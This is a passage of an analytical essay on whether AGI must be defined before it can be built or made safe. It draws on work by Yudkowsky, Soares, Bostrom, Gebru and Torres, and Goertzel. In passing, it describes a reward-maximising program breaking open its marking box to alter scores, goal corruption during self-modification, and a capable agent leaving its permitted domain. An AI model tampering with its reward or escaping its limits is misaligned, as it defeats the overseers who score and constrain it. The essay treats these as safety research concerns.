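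Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus co-authored the 2025 definition with ten abilities, and several of the ten tasks look more like tests of superintelligence. The complaint is fair about terminology, but switching back to the earlier definition would not establish that Astra is an AGI, because nobody has published Astra's score on it.

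The same models can count as AGI or fall short of it, depending on the definition, without anyone being wrong about the facts. For Agüera y Arcas, AGI arrived when machines began to have language. By the *Nature* comment's definition, it had arrived by early 2026. It has not arrived for anyone who requires a machine to do most jobs reliably or make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Huxiu takes the disagreement as a sign that AGI has not arrived, because a real arrival would end the argument. That doesn't follow, since people with different definitions would go on disagreeing even about a machine they understood perfectly.

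Part of the dispute is factual, however. Quattrociocchi and colleagues predicted that models would become unstable when conditions changed only slightly, while the *Nature* comment treats errors as compatible with intelligence because people make them too. Researchers can measure how often models fail, and on what. On Google DeepMind's exam of easy questions, for example, the best models could answer every question, but not on every attempt. A person with that record would still count as generally intelligent, but would probably lose a job that depended on answering such questions correctly.

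## Whether a general intelligence can be built before it is defined

OpenAI built GPT-6 Astra while people were still arguing about what would count as AGI, and the debate does not seem to have slowed its engineers. This is a problem for an older argument that nobody can deliberately build a general intelligence without first being able to define one.

### The argument from a criterion of success

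The argument is roughly that people can't build something on purpose without a way to tell whether they have built it. That test has to be exact enough to choose between designs, since builders spend most of their time comparing things that don't work yet. On this view, "general intelligence" provides no such test, so people might build one by accident but could not aim for it.

Suppose a team has two prototypes, one better at translation and the other better at planning journeys, and neither can do much else. The phrase "general intelligence" alone does not settle which is closer to the goal. Comparing them with the human level may not help either. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) points out that people differ enormously, and that there is no standard set of tasks to compare them on, no agreed way to combine the scores and no fixed budget of resources. Pat Hayes, a past president of the main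 professional association for AI researchers, once declined to predict when human-level AI would arrive because he did not accept that the notion was meaningful.

A definition can also determine what researchers try to build. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) cites the AGI researcher Pei Wang, who called a definition the "cornerstone of a research paradigm". Wang defines intelligence as adaptation with limited resources, so researchers who follow him have little reason to work on a method that needs unlimited computing power. Researchers who use Legg and Hutter's definition might start with such a method.

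The best support for the argument is Yudkowsky's comparison of a good measure of intelligence to lift, in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*. Suppose a machine weighs 3,000 newtons and its wings produce 2,000 newtons of lift at 10 metres per second. Lift is proportional to wing area and to the square of airspeed, so the machine needs 50% more wing area (ignoring the extra weight) or a speed of about 12.2 metres per second. A rival of the same weight that produces 2,400 newtons is closer to flying, although neither can take off yet. A judge who asks only whether the machines are indistinguishable from birds will fail both and not learn which one to improve.

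Yudkowsky turned the analogy against his own field in *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* (2008). He listed five plans for building AI without understanding intelligence:

- buy a supercomputer as fast as a brain and run the best neural networks on it
- wait for the internet to become complex enough
- type in a vast number of common-sense facts
- scan a human brain and copy it
- simulate evolution

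He thought much of their appeal came from imagining that one could hit the problem with "a really big rock", such as a quadrillion dollars. He conceded that copying the brain and simulating evolution would work eventually, though simulating evolution might need a computer the size of the Moon.

A year earlier, Yudkowsky had made the same complaint in *Artificial Addition* (2007), a parable that uses the same comparison with engineers who store every sum. Some of the experts in its imaginary world want a machine that learns sums by reading the Web, others want more computing power, and others want to train a neural network to add without anyone knowing how it does so. Yudkowsky wrote that such "clever ideas never work", and he meant them all to sound foolish because the experts were missing a basic insight and would do anything except look for it.

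The Wright brothers tested about two hundred model wings in a wind tunnel and measured the lift of each with a balance. Someone with no theory of why air holds wings up could still use the balance to tell which wing lifts more. So the analogy between flight and AI shows that builders need something they can measure, but it is weaker evidence that they need to understand what they are measuring.

### Solving the problem for a computer the size of Jupiter

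Nate Soares, who succeeded Muehlhauser as head of MIRI, argued more carefully for theory in *MIRI's Approach* (2015). He thought researchers should work out how they would solve a problem with unlimited computing power before looking for a practical method.

In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe argued that the Mechanical Turk, a touring machine that supposedly played chess, had to be a hoax. He reasoned that each step in a calculating machine follows necessarily from the one before, whereas no chess move has to follow from the last. A person was indeed hidden inside, but Poe was wrong about what machines could do. In 1950, the mathematician Claude Shannon explained how a computer could, in principle, be programmed to play perfect chess.

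The method works backwards from the end of the game. Suppose a player has two possible moves, and the game will end after the opponent's reply. The first move lets the opponent choose between losing and winning, and the second between losing and a draw. A sensible opponent will pick the reply that is worst for the player, so the player should choose the second move, which leads to a draw rather than a loss. A computer with unlimited time could do this for every line of play from the opening position.

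Soares counted another forty-six years before Deep Blue, which relied on approximations. But he thought someone who knew only what Poe knew would not have been ready to start writing a practical chess program. In his view, anyone who can't say how they would write a program for a computer the size of Jupiter is probably missing some important concepts.

Soares then tried this test on a machine with one simple goal, to make the universe contain as much diamond as possible. Diamond is easy to define as carbon atoms that each bond to four others, but nobody knew how to write the program. The machine would have to model the world, predict the result of each plan, and choose the plan that led to the most diamond. The known brute-force method (roughly, AIXI) tries every possible program as a hypothesis about where its observations come from. Such a hypothesis might predict every pixel from a camera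 without containing anything labelled "carbon atom", so the machine couldn't count the diamonds in its predictions. It would also have to keep the same goal after discovering that atoms are made of smaller particles.

An exact definition of the target is therefore not enough to build the machine. Soares's diamond example is in some ways a better argument for theory than the flight analogy, because the difficulty it describes cannot come from a vague definition.

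He contrasted it with tasks that come with a score, such as answering questions from an indestructible box that shows a picture, asks about it and marks the answers. Researchers already knew how to write a program that, with unlimited computing power, would become very good at answering, and the same went for a box that asked questions about a conversation. The program only has to find the answers that bring the highest marks, so it doesn't matter that its hypotheses are opaque. The box has to be indestructible because the program might otherwise get the highest marks by breaking it open and altering it.

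Soares divided open problems in AI into those that researchers could solve in principle but not in practice, and those they could not solve even in principle. MIRI worked on the second kind. He noted that DeepMind's founders had named the completion of Legg's thesis, which dealt with the first kind, as one of four signs that the time was right to start work on AGI. But he thought neural network researchers could probably have got quite far without any formal understanding of probability, so he was not claiming that practice must always wait for theory.

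### Precision at the end of research

Muehlhauser defended starting without a precise definition in MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* (2013). He quoted the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who said that people cannot start with anything precise and have to achieve precision along the way. The physicist Milan Ćirković agreed, and gave the example of "number", which mathematicians defined properly only in the twentieth century, after developing axiomatic set theory. Muehlhauser also cited the square root of −1, which mathematicians used for about two hundred years before they worked out what it meant.

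His main example was the self-driving car, on which engineers made progress without agreeing on exactly what counted as one. People have described such cars vaguely since the 1930s. It is unclear whether the term covers a car that follows a buried cable, or a modified 1955 Studebaker that could brake for obstacles but made only preprogrammed turns. In 1995, a car called Navlab drove across the United States and controlled itself for 98.2% of the trip. By 2013, Google's cars had driven more than 500,000 miles under computer control without an accident, but they still struggled with snow and difficult merges.

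Muehlhauser conceded in a footnote that these engineers had many precise measures, including accident rates, speed and how often a car got stuck. If one prototype needs help every ten miles and another every hundred, engineers can choose between them without knowing whether either is self-driving. Similarly, a medieval merchant could check a sum without being able to define a number. Muehlhauser's examples show that builders can do without an exact definition of their goal, but not that they can do without an exact way to compare two attempts, which is what the second premise of the argument requires.

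He thought AI researchers were in much the same position, with plenty of precise measures but little idea how much each improvement contributed to AGI.

In 2013, Yudkowsky gave a reason to avoid defining intelligence too early. If somebody asks why fire is hot, and somebody else wants to know exactly what "fire" means, he wrote, it is presumptuous to answer that fire is the release of phlogiston, a substance chemists once believed burning things gave off. He thought it wiser to point at the "bright orangey-red hot stuff" coming out of a heap of sticks and leave phlogiston for the explanation. Chemists later found that phlogiston does not exist. Anyone who had made it part of the definition would have had to conclude that fire did not exist either, instead of simply changing their theory of fire.

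He suggested treating intelligence in the same way, as the "smartish stuff coming out of brains" that can play chess, price bonds and invent guns. *General intelligence* makes a similar point about "theory-laden" definitions, which are based on a hypothesis about how general intelligence works. For example, someone who had treated Yudkowsky's 2002 account of a mind on five levels as a definition might have refused to call a system general, whatever it could do, because nobody had designed a store of concepts for it.

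Pointing to examples of intelligence is enough for asking what would happen if a machine had a lot of it, which was Yudkowsky's purpose in 2013. He said he had devised his own definition, efficient cross-domain optimisation, for other work on machine intelligence. Examples alone help a builder much less, just as being able to point at birds does little to help someone build a flying machine.

The blog Theories of Intelligence uses the flight analogy to argue that anyone can see progress without a definition. People may once have argued about whether the Wright brothers had really achieved flight, but supersonic jets make that argument pointless. This is true, and probably applies to AI too. But recognising a jet as a flying machine is easier than deciding which of two prototypes that cannot yet fly deserves more money.

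### What evolution shows

Evolution produced general intelligence without a definition, which seems to refute the claim that one is necessary. Yudkowsky accepted that this process works but replied, as he had about efficiency, that it needed billions of years and a vast number of experiments. On this view, understanding lets people build general intelligence sooner.

A commenter on *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* objected that Yudkowsky had overestimated how slow evolution is, because his mathematics applied only to species that reproduce asexually. Sexual reproduction combines the genes of two parents, so it can try much larger changes than single mutations do. The commenter said this speeds up the search in proportion to the square root of the genome's length, or about a thousandfold for a genome with a million positions. Yudkowsky answered that he had based his estimate on how long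 evolution took on Earth, not on a calculation. That is a fair answer, although Earth's history is only one trial, and a programmer could presumably select for intelligence more directly than nature did.

Evolution had something like a criterion. An animal's genes became more common if it left more surviving offspring than its rivals, and this was exact enough to favor one design over another in every generation. The criterion didn't include intelligence or the ability to do physics or contract law. So a process that selects for one thing can produce a general ability as a side effect, if the ability helps with that thing. Developers of language models relied on the same possibility, with a different criterion and far fewer resources.

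### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, or parameters, which start out more or less random. Developers first train it to predict text:

1. The computer takes a passage from an enormous collection of writing and gives the model the beginning, such as "The kettle began to".
2. The model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). It might give "boil" 20% and "whistle" 10%.
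3. The computer looks up the word that actually came next and scores the model by the logarithm of the probability it gave to that word. If the word was "whistle", the score is log₂ 0.1, or about −3.3.
4. For each parameter, the computer calculates whether a slight increase would raise or lower the score, and moves the parameter a little in the better direction. This is gradient descent. The model might now give "whistle" 12%, which would score about −3.1.

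The computer repeats this over trillions of tokens.

*More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), explains why predictions are scored by the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. Suppose a model knows that the sky is blue on 80% of days and grey on the rest, and it has to give a probability for blue. If its score were simply the probability it gave to the right answer, it would do best on average by saying 100%. Taking the logarithm makes its honest estimate, 80%, the best answer.

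| Probability given to blue | Average score using the probability itself | Average score using its logarithm (base 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.62 | −0.76 |
| 80% | 0.68 | −0.72 |
| 90% | 0.74 | −0.79 |
| 100% | 0.80 | Minus infinity |

Logarithms also add when probabilities multiply. If a model gives an 80% probability to a blue sky, and 50% to dry ground when the sky is blue, it gives 40% to both together. The logarithms of the first two numbers (−0.32 and −1) sum to the logarithm of the third (−1.32). The score for a page is therefore the sum of the scores for its tokens, and theorists knew all this long before ChatGPT.

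Manning's *How does GPT Learn?* adds that a training score has to be specific, computable and smooth. A count of correct guesses isn't smooth. If the model gives the right word a probability of 30% and a wrong word 50%, raising the right word to 31% leaves the model's best guess wrong, so the count doesn't change and gradient descent gets no signal. The logarithm of the right word's probability increases even with that small gain.

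This objective is narrow, but the text covers many subjects. If a page contains "37 × 24 =", a model that can multiply will give a higher probability to 888 than one that predicts only that some number comes next. At the end of a detective story, a model that has kept track of the clues will make a better guess at the murderer's name. Gradient descent encourages anything that improves prediction, which often includes understanding the world but also includes memorising phrases. The supplement's claim that "Predicting tokens requires understanding the world" is therefore slightly too strong.

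Developers then train the model with rewards for doing tasks well. For example, the model might write sixteen programs for one request, four of which pass a set of tests. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the choices in those four programs more likely and the choices in the other twelve less likely. Nobody has to supply a correct program or explain how to write one. When answers can't be checked automatically, people or other models rate them.

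Neither training stage directly measures generality. The score in the first stage doesn't count how many domains a model can handle, and a reward for passing tests doesn't measure ability in law or chess. Yet the resulting models can do useful work in all these fields, and the best of them can learn unfamiliar games about as efficiently as people. Developers chose very varied text and tasks partly because they hoped for broad ability, but they could not have worked out from the objective which abilities would appear.

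### Definitions, objectives and theories

A builder might have any of three things: a definition of the target, which states what would count as success; a training objective, which is a number that the building process is designed to raise; and a theory of the result, which explains why the finished system behaves as it does. These are easy to confuse because Deep Blue's programmers had all three.

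| Builder | Definition of the target | Score to improve | Theory of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue's programmers | Exact (the rules of chess) | Estimated strength of a position | Complete |
| Engineers of self-driving cars | Loose | Accident rates, distance without help and others | Partial |
| Evolution | None | In effect, surviving offspring | None |
| Developers of language models | Several, all disputed | Prediction score, then task rewards | Very little |

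In *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, another part of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people wrote Deep Blue's code by hand, so anyone can look up what each piece does and how it fits with the rest. Knowing a language model's overall architecture does not reveal what its individual parameters do. They suggest that experts who object that they do understand AI usually mean that they understand the training. They also guess that research into how AI systems work internally has reached less than one-thousandth of a designer's understanding of a machine, though they admit that nobody calculated this figure.

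Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) reports that building language models can feel more like gardening than engineering. Martin Wattenberg of Harvard University compared it to growing a tomato plant, which someone can water and weed without knowing how it works. Researchers have begun to explain how models represent concepts and carry out some simple tasks.

The argument from a criterion of success therefore fails because the criterion did not have to come from a definition of general intelligence. Builders did need a criterion exact enough to choose between designs, but a developer can prefer the network that better predicts unseen text without any view on what intelligence is. That criterion worked because getting better at prediction happened to produce general ability too.

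Someone could defend the argument by denying that current models are generally intelligent and saying that general intelligence must still be defined before anyone can build it. This is consistent, but it makes the argument much less interesting. By nearly any proposed definition, current models are much closer to general intelligence than Deep Blue was, and developers built them without agreeing on a definition. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed ten scores that a team could now use to rank two prototypes, but they published them only after GPT-5 existed. Such a list might help developers fix the remaining weaknesses, such as long-term memory, because a score of zero would show them what to work on, but whether it will is an open question.

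Soares's test holds up better than the flight analogy. As MIRI has noted, researchers already knew how to use unlimited computing to predict any source of data at least as well, in the long run, as any other computable method would. They could therefore solve text prediction in principle but not in practice, and training a neural network is a practical approximation. Tasks with a reward resemble the box that marks answers. The diamond machine is different because its goal is about carbon atoms, and a score for predicting text does not specify such a goal. The success of language models is thus no evidence that researchers now know how to give a machine an exact goal in the physical world.

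### The 2025 book on systems that are grown

Yudkowsky and Soares's book argues that building superintelligence with present methods would kill everyone. Its second chapter is called "Grown, Not Crafted", and the supplement attributes recent progress to finding ways to grow AIs, not to understanding intelligence better. It says that attempts to understand intelligence met with "years of dead ends and stagnation". Another page, *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, says, "You don't need a precise definition of intelligence to build intelligence." People made fire, for example, long before they understood combustion.

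This revises Yudkowsky's earlier position, at least on what would work. The experts he made fun of in 2007 wanted to have AI learn from the Web, use more computing power and train neural networks without knowing how the networks did things. Developers later built language models in roughly this way. In 2008 he conceded only that copying the brain or simulating evolution would eventually succeed, and did not say the same of running neural networks on a huge computer.

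*The world where LLMs are possible* (2023), by one of Yudkowsky's readers, reaches a similar verdict. It praises *Artificial Addition* as witty and enlightening but finds that it "aged not so well". A commenter there defended the parable, saying it was more about research that leaves everyone as confused as before than about whether people could build things without understanding them. On this reading, building a language model that can add does not help anyone understand arithmetic. This is a good defence of half the parable, since Yudkowsky did want people to face their confusion. But he also wrote that the clever ideas never work, and language models are a clever idea that worked.

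Some of Yudkowsky's critics at the time came closer to predicting how AI would develop. In a comment on *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, one reader expected insight to play "some small part", alongside a great deal of parameter tweaking that nobody understood. Another warned that some systems are just a mass of details. Yudkowsky replied to the second that whether a compact insight exists and whether anyone will find it soon are separate questions. In 2025 he and Soares still hold a similar view, arguing that the messiness of ChatGPT doesn't show that intelligence has to be messy. Human brains evolved to chip handaxes and went on to invent nuclear reactors, which they think suggests some underlying pattern to discover.

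Growing an AI also takes more understanding than the word "growing" might suggest. According to the supplement, a programmer who reads about gradient descent and tries it will quickly run into errors, and some of the fixes took decades to find. But these were insights into how to train networks, not the missing insight into intelligence that Yudkowsky had told people to look for.

He still prefers understanding first. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?* says its authors wish people would understand general intelligence better before trying to build it. It acknowledges that there is no mature formal theory of generality, and that its authors can't formally define "a wider range of environments". It recommends judging generality by how much a system learns instead of how much it knows. A driver who memorises three routes may be quicker on those three than one who studies a map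 of the town, but the driver who studies the map can also go everywhere else.

The book also uses a simpler definition of intelligence than the one from 2008. It divides intelligence into prediction and steering, and counts anything that does this work as intelligent, just as a rocket motor and a hamster in a wheel both count as engines. The division helps explain why developers could grow AI systems. Predictions can be scored in essentially one good way, so developers could train a model to predict without first agreeing on goals. Steering has no such standard, because two equally skilled generals may be fighting for opposite sides. Once developers reward a model for completing tasks, someone has to choose which outcomes to reward.

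### AGI as a goal for research

AGI may be a poor goal for a research field even if people can build a general intelligence without defining it. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) list six traps that they think talk of AGI makes worse. One is an illusion of consensus, in which people assume they want the same thing because they use the same word. Another is the "goal lottery", in which luck or money leads a field to adopt a goal with little scientific or social merit. They give the pursuit of top benchmark scores as an example, and doubt that even Chollet's ARC tests do more good than harm.

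The most original trap that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe is "generality debt", which they compare to shortcuts in software that take more work to fix later. A team that promises a general system can put off deciding what the system is for. The paper counts eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning, including the variety of tasks, the variety of data and the ability to handle cases that did not appear in training. Suppose a hospital buys a "general" assistant that can summarise notes and read scans. If nobody has decided which of these it must do reliably, nobody can say whether it has passed its tests, and the hospital will have to decide after the assistant is already in use.

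They also think that vague goals encourage bad science, because a researcher who never says what result would count against a claim can fit almost any result to it. They recommend many specific goals instead of a single unifying one, and want more communities and disciplines to help choose them. If the field insists on one overall goal, they would like it to be supporting and benefiting human beings, which is a decent aim but hardly more specific than AGI.

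Researchers could improve the definition instead of dropping the goal, an option Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider. They credit Morris and colleagues' levels of AGI with avoiding some of the traps, and admit they cannot rule out a version of AGI that avoids them all. But they think people mostly want AGI as a goal because they hope it will give the whole field one vision, which conflicts with having many goals. They also think the word stirs up hype however carefully anyone defines it. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, published later the same year, answers the complaint about vagueness fairly well, but its percentage score may well add to the hype.

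*What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) agrees that hype and wild speculation surround AGI but defends AGI research as well established and rigorous. It sets a fairly concrete goal, an "artificial scientist" that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist and can plan, prioritise and perform useful experiments. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) accepts the goal but argues that pursuing AGI directly is premature under any definition, because researchers have not yet developed the intermediate abilities it depends on.

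The history of language models is evidence against one version of the critics' case, that a disputed goal prevents technical progress. Developers who pursued the goal made progress because they worked from day to day on improving specific measures, such as prediction error, which is close to what Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend for engineering. This history does much less to answer their question about whether the goal was worth choosing, because a lower prediction error cannot show that people needed a general system more than, say, a hundred reliable narrow ones.

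The same history also lends some support to their case for variety. They point out that the field neglected deep learning for decades, partly because its gatekeepers favoured other approaches, while industry invested heavily in expert systems built on handwritten rules. Yudkowsky, who wanted a theory of intelligence before anyone built an intelligent machine, rejected neural networks too. If research money had gone only to projects that fitted his account of intelligence, developers would probably have taken much longer to find the method that worked.

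## Whether a general intelligence can be made safe before it is defined

Developers of language models managed without a definition of general intelligence because they had a score to improve. Safety is harder to score, because a machine that does no harm in a million tested situations may do great harm in an untested one. Many writers have therefore argued that people must specify something exactly before they build or release a general system, but these writers disagree about what needs to be specified.

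### Ability, aims and scope

Suppose a farmer wants to know whether he can safely leave a new sheepdog alone. He could ask what it can do, such as how fast it runs and whether it can open a latch. He could ask what it wants, since a dog that wants to gather sheep and one that wants to chase them may look alike at first. Or he could ask where it will be, since even a dog that chases sheep will do no harm in an empty field with a good fence.

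These questions affect one another. The dog's aims matter once it can open the gate, so a cleverer dog may need better aims as well as a better fence. But answering one doesn't answer the others. The farmer could know exactly how clever the dog is and still not know whether it likes to chase sheep.

The formal definitions of intelligence deliberately measure ability and not aims. By Yudkowsky's measure, for example, a machine that cures a disease and one that spreads it could have the same score in bits. An inspector who knew a system's score would know something about how much damage it could do, and capability thresholds in regulation use the same idea. But the inspector would not know which outcomes the system would try to bring about.

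### The toaster, the reactor and Deep Blue

Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011) argued in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that general systems need a different kind of safety engineering from other machines. They started with machines whose designers can foresee what will happen. Designers of a nuclear reactor imagine valves failing, computers failing and the core heating up, and make sure that none of these events leads to a catastrophe. A toaster's designer imagines bread and how it will react to the heating element. Only the designer knows that the purpose is to make toast, so the toaster heats a cloth exactly as it heats bread, and the cloth may catch fire.

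Deep Blue's programmers could not work this way. There are far too many chess positions for anyone to write down a move for each, and a machine that followed the programmers' own choices would have played no better than they did. They had to give up predicting its moves to get a superhuman player. They still had good reason to be confident that its moves would tend to lead to positions that count as wins under the rules of chess. Bostrom and Yudkowsky call this a "non-local" criterion because it concerns where the moves lead rather than the moves themselves.

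A general system would act in thousands of contexts, including some that no human has ever encountered. Bostrom and Yudkowsky compared this to the millions of things people do to feed themselves. A farmer sows wheat, a lawyer drafts contracts and an angler sits by a river. No short description of their actions covers all three, but they all get food as a result. Similarly, there may be no list of good actions for a general machine to follow, so its designers would have to specify good behaviour by its consequences, such as not leading to harm to humans. A machine can meet that specification only if it works out the consequences of its own actions.

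In "The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence", Bostrom and Yudkowsky concluded that inspectors would have to verify what a general intelligence is trying to do, because nobody can check its behaviour in every context. They admitted that this sounds odd, like an engineer assuring people that his aeroplane's design is very safe when he has no idea whether it will flap its wings or fill itself with helium.

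According to the argument, designers must specify the machine's goals but need not define intelligence. Generality matters only because it puts the machine in situations nobody foresaw, and a rather stupid machine used everywhere would raise the same difficulty. "Harm" is hard to define. For example, a vaccine may save a thousand people and injure one, and an honest audit harms the embezzler it exposes. Deep Blue's programmers didn't have this problem because the rules of chess define a win exactly.

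Even a perfect specification of goals would not guarantee good results. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010) says that nobody could tell by inspecting Deep Blue that it would beat Kasparov, but an inspection might reveal that it searches for winning positions and not losing ones. Deep Blue lost its first match against Kasparov in 1996 and won the rematch in 1997, although it searched for winning positions in both. A machine whose goal is to avoid hurting people may likewise hurt them by mistake.

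Yudkowsky and colleagues thought tactical mistakes were tolerable, since an agent can learn from a failure and try again. They worried more about an AI that rewrites its own code, because it might make a million changes in sequence and even one catastrophic error would be unacceptable. If each change independently had a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the AI's goals, the chance that at least one would do so is about 63% (1 − 0.999999^1,000,000). It would be hard to show by ordinary testing that the risk per change was even that low. They hoped for proof instead, and thought it might be possible because computer chips are almost perfectly deterministic.

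Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that because there is no complete list of good actions, only a specification of consequences will do. This is the least secure step in their argument, because an incomplete list can still prevent a lot of harm. A bank can forbid its clerks to transfer more than £10,000 without a second signature, even if it hasn't defined good behaviour for them. An AI could work under the same rule. But a sufficiently able system may find a permitted way to reach the forbidden result, such as persuading two clerks to sign. Simple rules therefore seem most useful for systems of modest ability, and an inspector who relies on them needs to know roughly how able the system is.

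The conclusion also assumes that people can find out what a machine is trying to do. In a draft chapter on the global risks of AI, Yudkowsky (2006) explained why engineers can make promises about some machines. No method can determine, for every possible program, whether it multiplies numbers correctly, but chips still multiply reliably because engineers keep to designs they understand. Similarly, a civil engineer can design one bridge and show that it will hold at least 30 tons without working out what load every possible heap of steel would bear. She only has to show a minimum, which gives her a safety margin.

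In the same draft, he feared that researchers would build an AI by piling up algorithms that worked, without deeply understanding the whole, and would expect it to be friendly without good reason. Language models nearly fit this description. Their developers can look up every parameter but can't tell from them what goals the model has. So nobody can yet fully inspect these systems in the way Bostrom and Yudkowsky asked for.

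### Systems with no defined scope

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres started from nearly the same premise in 2024, although their politics are far from Bostrom and Yudkowsky's. They argue that the wish to build AGI comes from the twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics tradition. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of their paper, Jaiswal (2025) explains that they trace a line from eugenics through transhumanism to longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. They also think that warnings about human extinction let companies call themselves safety organisations while avoiding responsibility for harm they already cause.

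Gebru and Torres's engineering argument is independent of this history. Engineers normally test a product against a definite job. They can test a ladder by loading it with a heavy person's weight, because they know people will stand on it. A system that is supposed to do anything has no definite job, so nobody can say which tests would be enough. Gebru and Torres conclude that researchers should stop trying to build AGI and instead work on defined tasks for which they can develop safety procedures.

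One of their examples is Galactica, a language model that Meta advertised as able to summarise papers, solve mathematics problems "and more". According to Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, Meta withdrew the public demo after three days because users got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense on subjects from crushed glass to antisemitism. A model that only summarised papers could also have failed, but testers would have known to compare its summaries with the papers.

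Safety engineers have made similar complaints without the politics. *Safe AI* (2022) finds that established standards for aircraft and car software are hard to apply to AI systems, and notes that people mainly use AI where they can't know all the details of the situation in advance. Customers therefore want AI for its ability to handle situations that aren't fully specified, which is also what makes the standards hard to apply. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) calls safe general-purpose AI an "oxymoron" and recommends simpler systems for many uses where a failure could hurt someone.

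*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) argues that critics could gather evidence about predictive policing because each tool had one limited task. A police force that wants a program to forecast burglaries has to collect burglary records, and can then compare the forecasts with the burglaries that follow. If it instead asks a chatbot where to send its patrols, it needs no records and may never measure anything. On this account, scrutiny is lost as a direct result of the system being general, cheap and easy to use, so better design can't restore it.

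The best answer to Gebru and Torres is that a scope can be set for a particular use of a system, even if the system itself has none. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) agrees that general models have too many possible uses for their risks to be tractable to evaluate. It proposes borrowing from automated driving the "operational design domain", a statement of the conditions under which a vehicle may drive itself. A town might let a driverless shuttle run on one route, in daylight, at up to 30 kilometres an hour. Similarly, a hospital might use a general model only to turn English discharge notes into letters for adult patients, and could test it on a few thousand such notes.

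This turns "do not build it" into "do not use it without saying for what", which is a much easier rule to follow. But someone has to keep the system inside its domain. A shuttle can stop at the end of its route, but a nurse can paste anything into a chatbot, and a capable agent may find its own way out of its domain. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) adds that testers can evaluate likely uses they make up, but that this can't replace evaluating how people actually use a system and monitoring the effects.

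Bostrom and Yudkowsky, like Gebru and Torres, accept that nobody can test a general system's behaviour context by context. Employers already hire people for jobs with no fixed scope without testing them this way. A school doesn't test a new teacher in every situation she will face. The head trusts her to handle a fire or a bomb threat because he thinks he knows roughly what she will be trying to do. Bostrom and Yudkowsky want similar trust for machines, based on much stronger evidence, while Gebru and Torres think people should stay with machines that don't require it.

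A better definition of AGI would not answer Gebru and Torres's objection about testing, although they also complain that the term is undefined. Legg and Hutter's definition is exact, but it covers every environment that a computer could simulate, which makes the testing problem as bad as it could be.

### Goertzel's case for building first

Goertzel rejected the demand for a specification altogether. In a 2010 essay on the website of the IEET, a think tank concerned with new technologies, he attacked what he called the Singularity Institute's "Scary Idea". This was the claim that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a design that is provably safe, or close to it, will very probably end the human race. The Singularity Institute had helped fund his open-source AGI project, OpenCog, in 2008, and he had held the title of director of research at the institute.

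He could not find the argument for the idea written down anywhere, so he reconstructed it from four claims:

- a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans
- human values are fragile, so an AI with roughly human values might soon lose all respect for the real ones
- an AGI that reached a certain level would quite likely improve itself very fast
- such a rapid improvement would probably end badly unless the AGI started from a provably friendly design

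He thought the first claim was fairly plausible and doubted the others. Human values had changed many times and seemed robust to him. He also expected an AGI to approach dangerous levels of ability gradually, obviously matching a highly intelligent person before any sudden leap.

Goertzel doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. A proof about a physical machine assumes some laws of physics, and physicists revise those. People also don't know how to turn the everyday idea of safety into a mathematical goal, and proving that a machine will pursue a goal is of little use if the goal is wrong. He also suspected that any general intelligence running on realistic hardware has to be somewhat unpredictable. He had sketched a design, GOLEM, that might be provably safe, but it needed far too much computing power to build.

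Goertzel's point about unpredictability is weaker than it looks. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had never promised to predict what an AGI would do, and Deep Blue shows that a machine can make unpredictable moves while pursuing a clear aim. Goertzel would need to show that the aims themselves must be unpredictable. His point about *G* is much stronger, and Yudkowsky largely agreed with it. Two years later, Yudkowsky complained that critics had portrayed him as using mathematics to hide from uncertainty. He had never thought that a proof alone would make an AI safe, because most goals that sound good at first would be fatal if a machine pursued them reliably. He thought most of the work would go into choosing the right thing to prove.

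Goertzel wanted researchers to build early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers, video game characters and robot butlers, and study how they behaved. He expected these experiments to lead to a theory of AGI ethics. Humanity could then decide together whether to go on, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technologies. He also considered delay harmful, since people were dying of diseases that an AGI might cure.

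AI companies have followed the earlier parts of this plan fairly closely. They build systems, study them and fix some of the problems they find. The experiments have taught researchers things nobody had worked out in advance, such as which training methods reduce sycophancy. But the collective decision that was meant to come at the end hasn't happened, and companies have gone on to build stronger systems without waiting for the theory.

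Testing also cannot rule out rare failures. If a system passes all of 10,000 independent tests, a statistician can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about 0.03% of the time. At a million uses a day, that still allows up to about 300 failures daily, which may be acceptable for a chatbot that recommends films. The calculation also holds only if the tests resemble real uses, which nobody can promise for a general system.

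### Karnofsky's tools and Yudkowsky's reply

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a different criticism of the Singularity Institute in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). He asked readers to imagine that the institute had a seemingly airtight argument that its AGI was friendly, and that a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked it. Even then, he thought the chance of disaster would be above 90% if the institute switched the AGI on.

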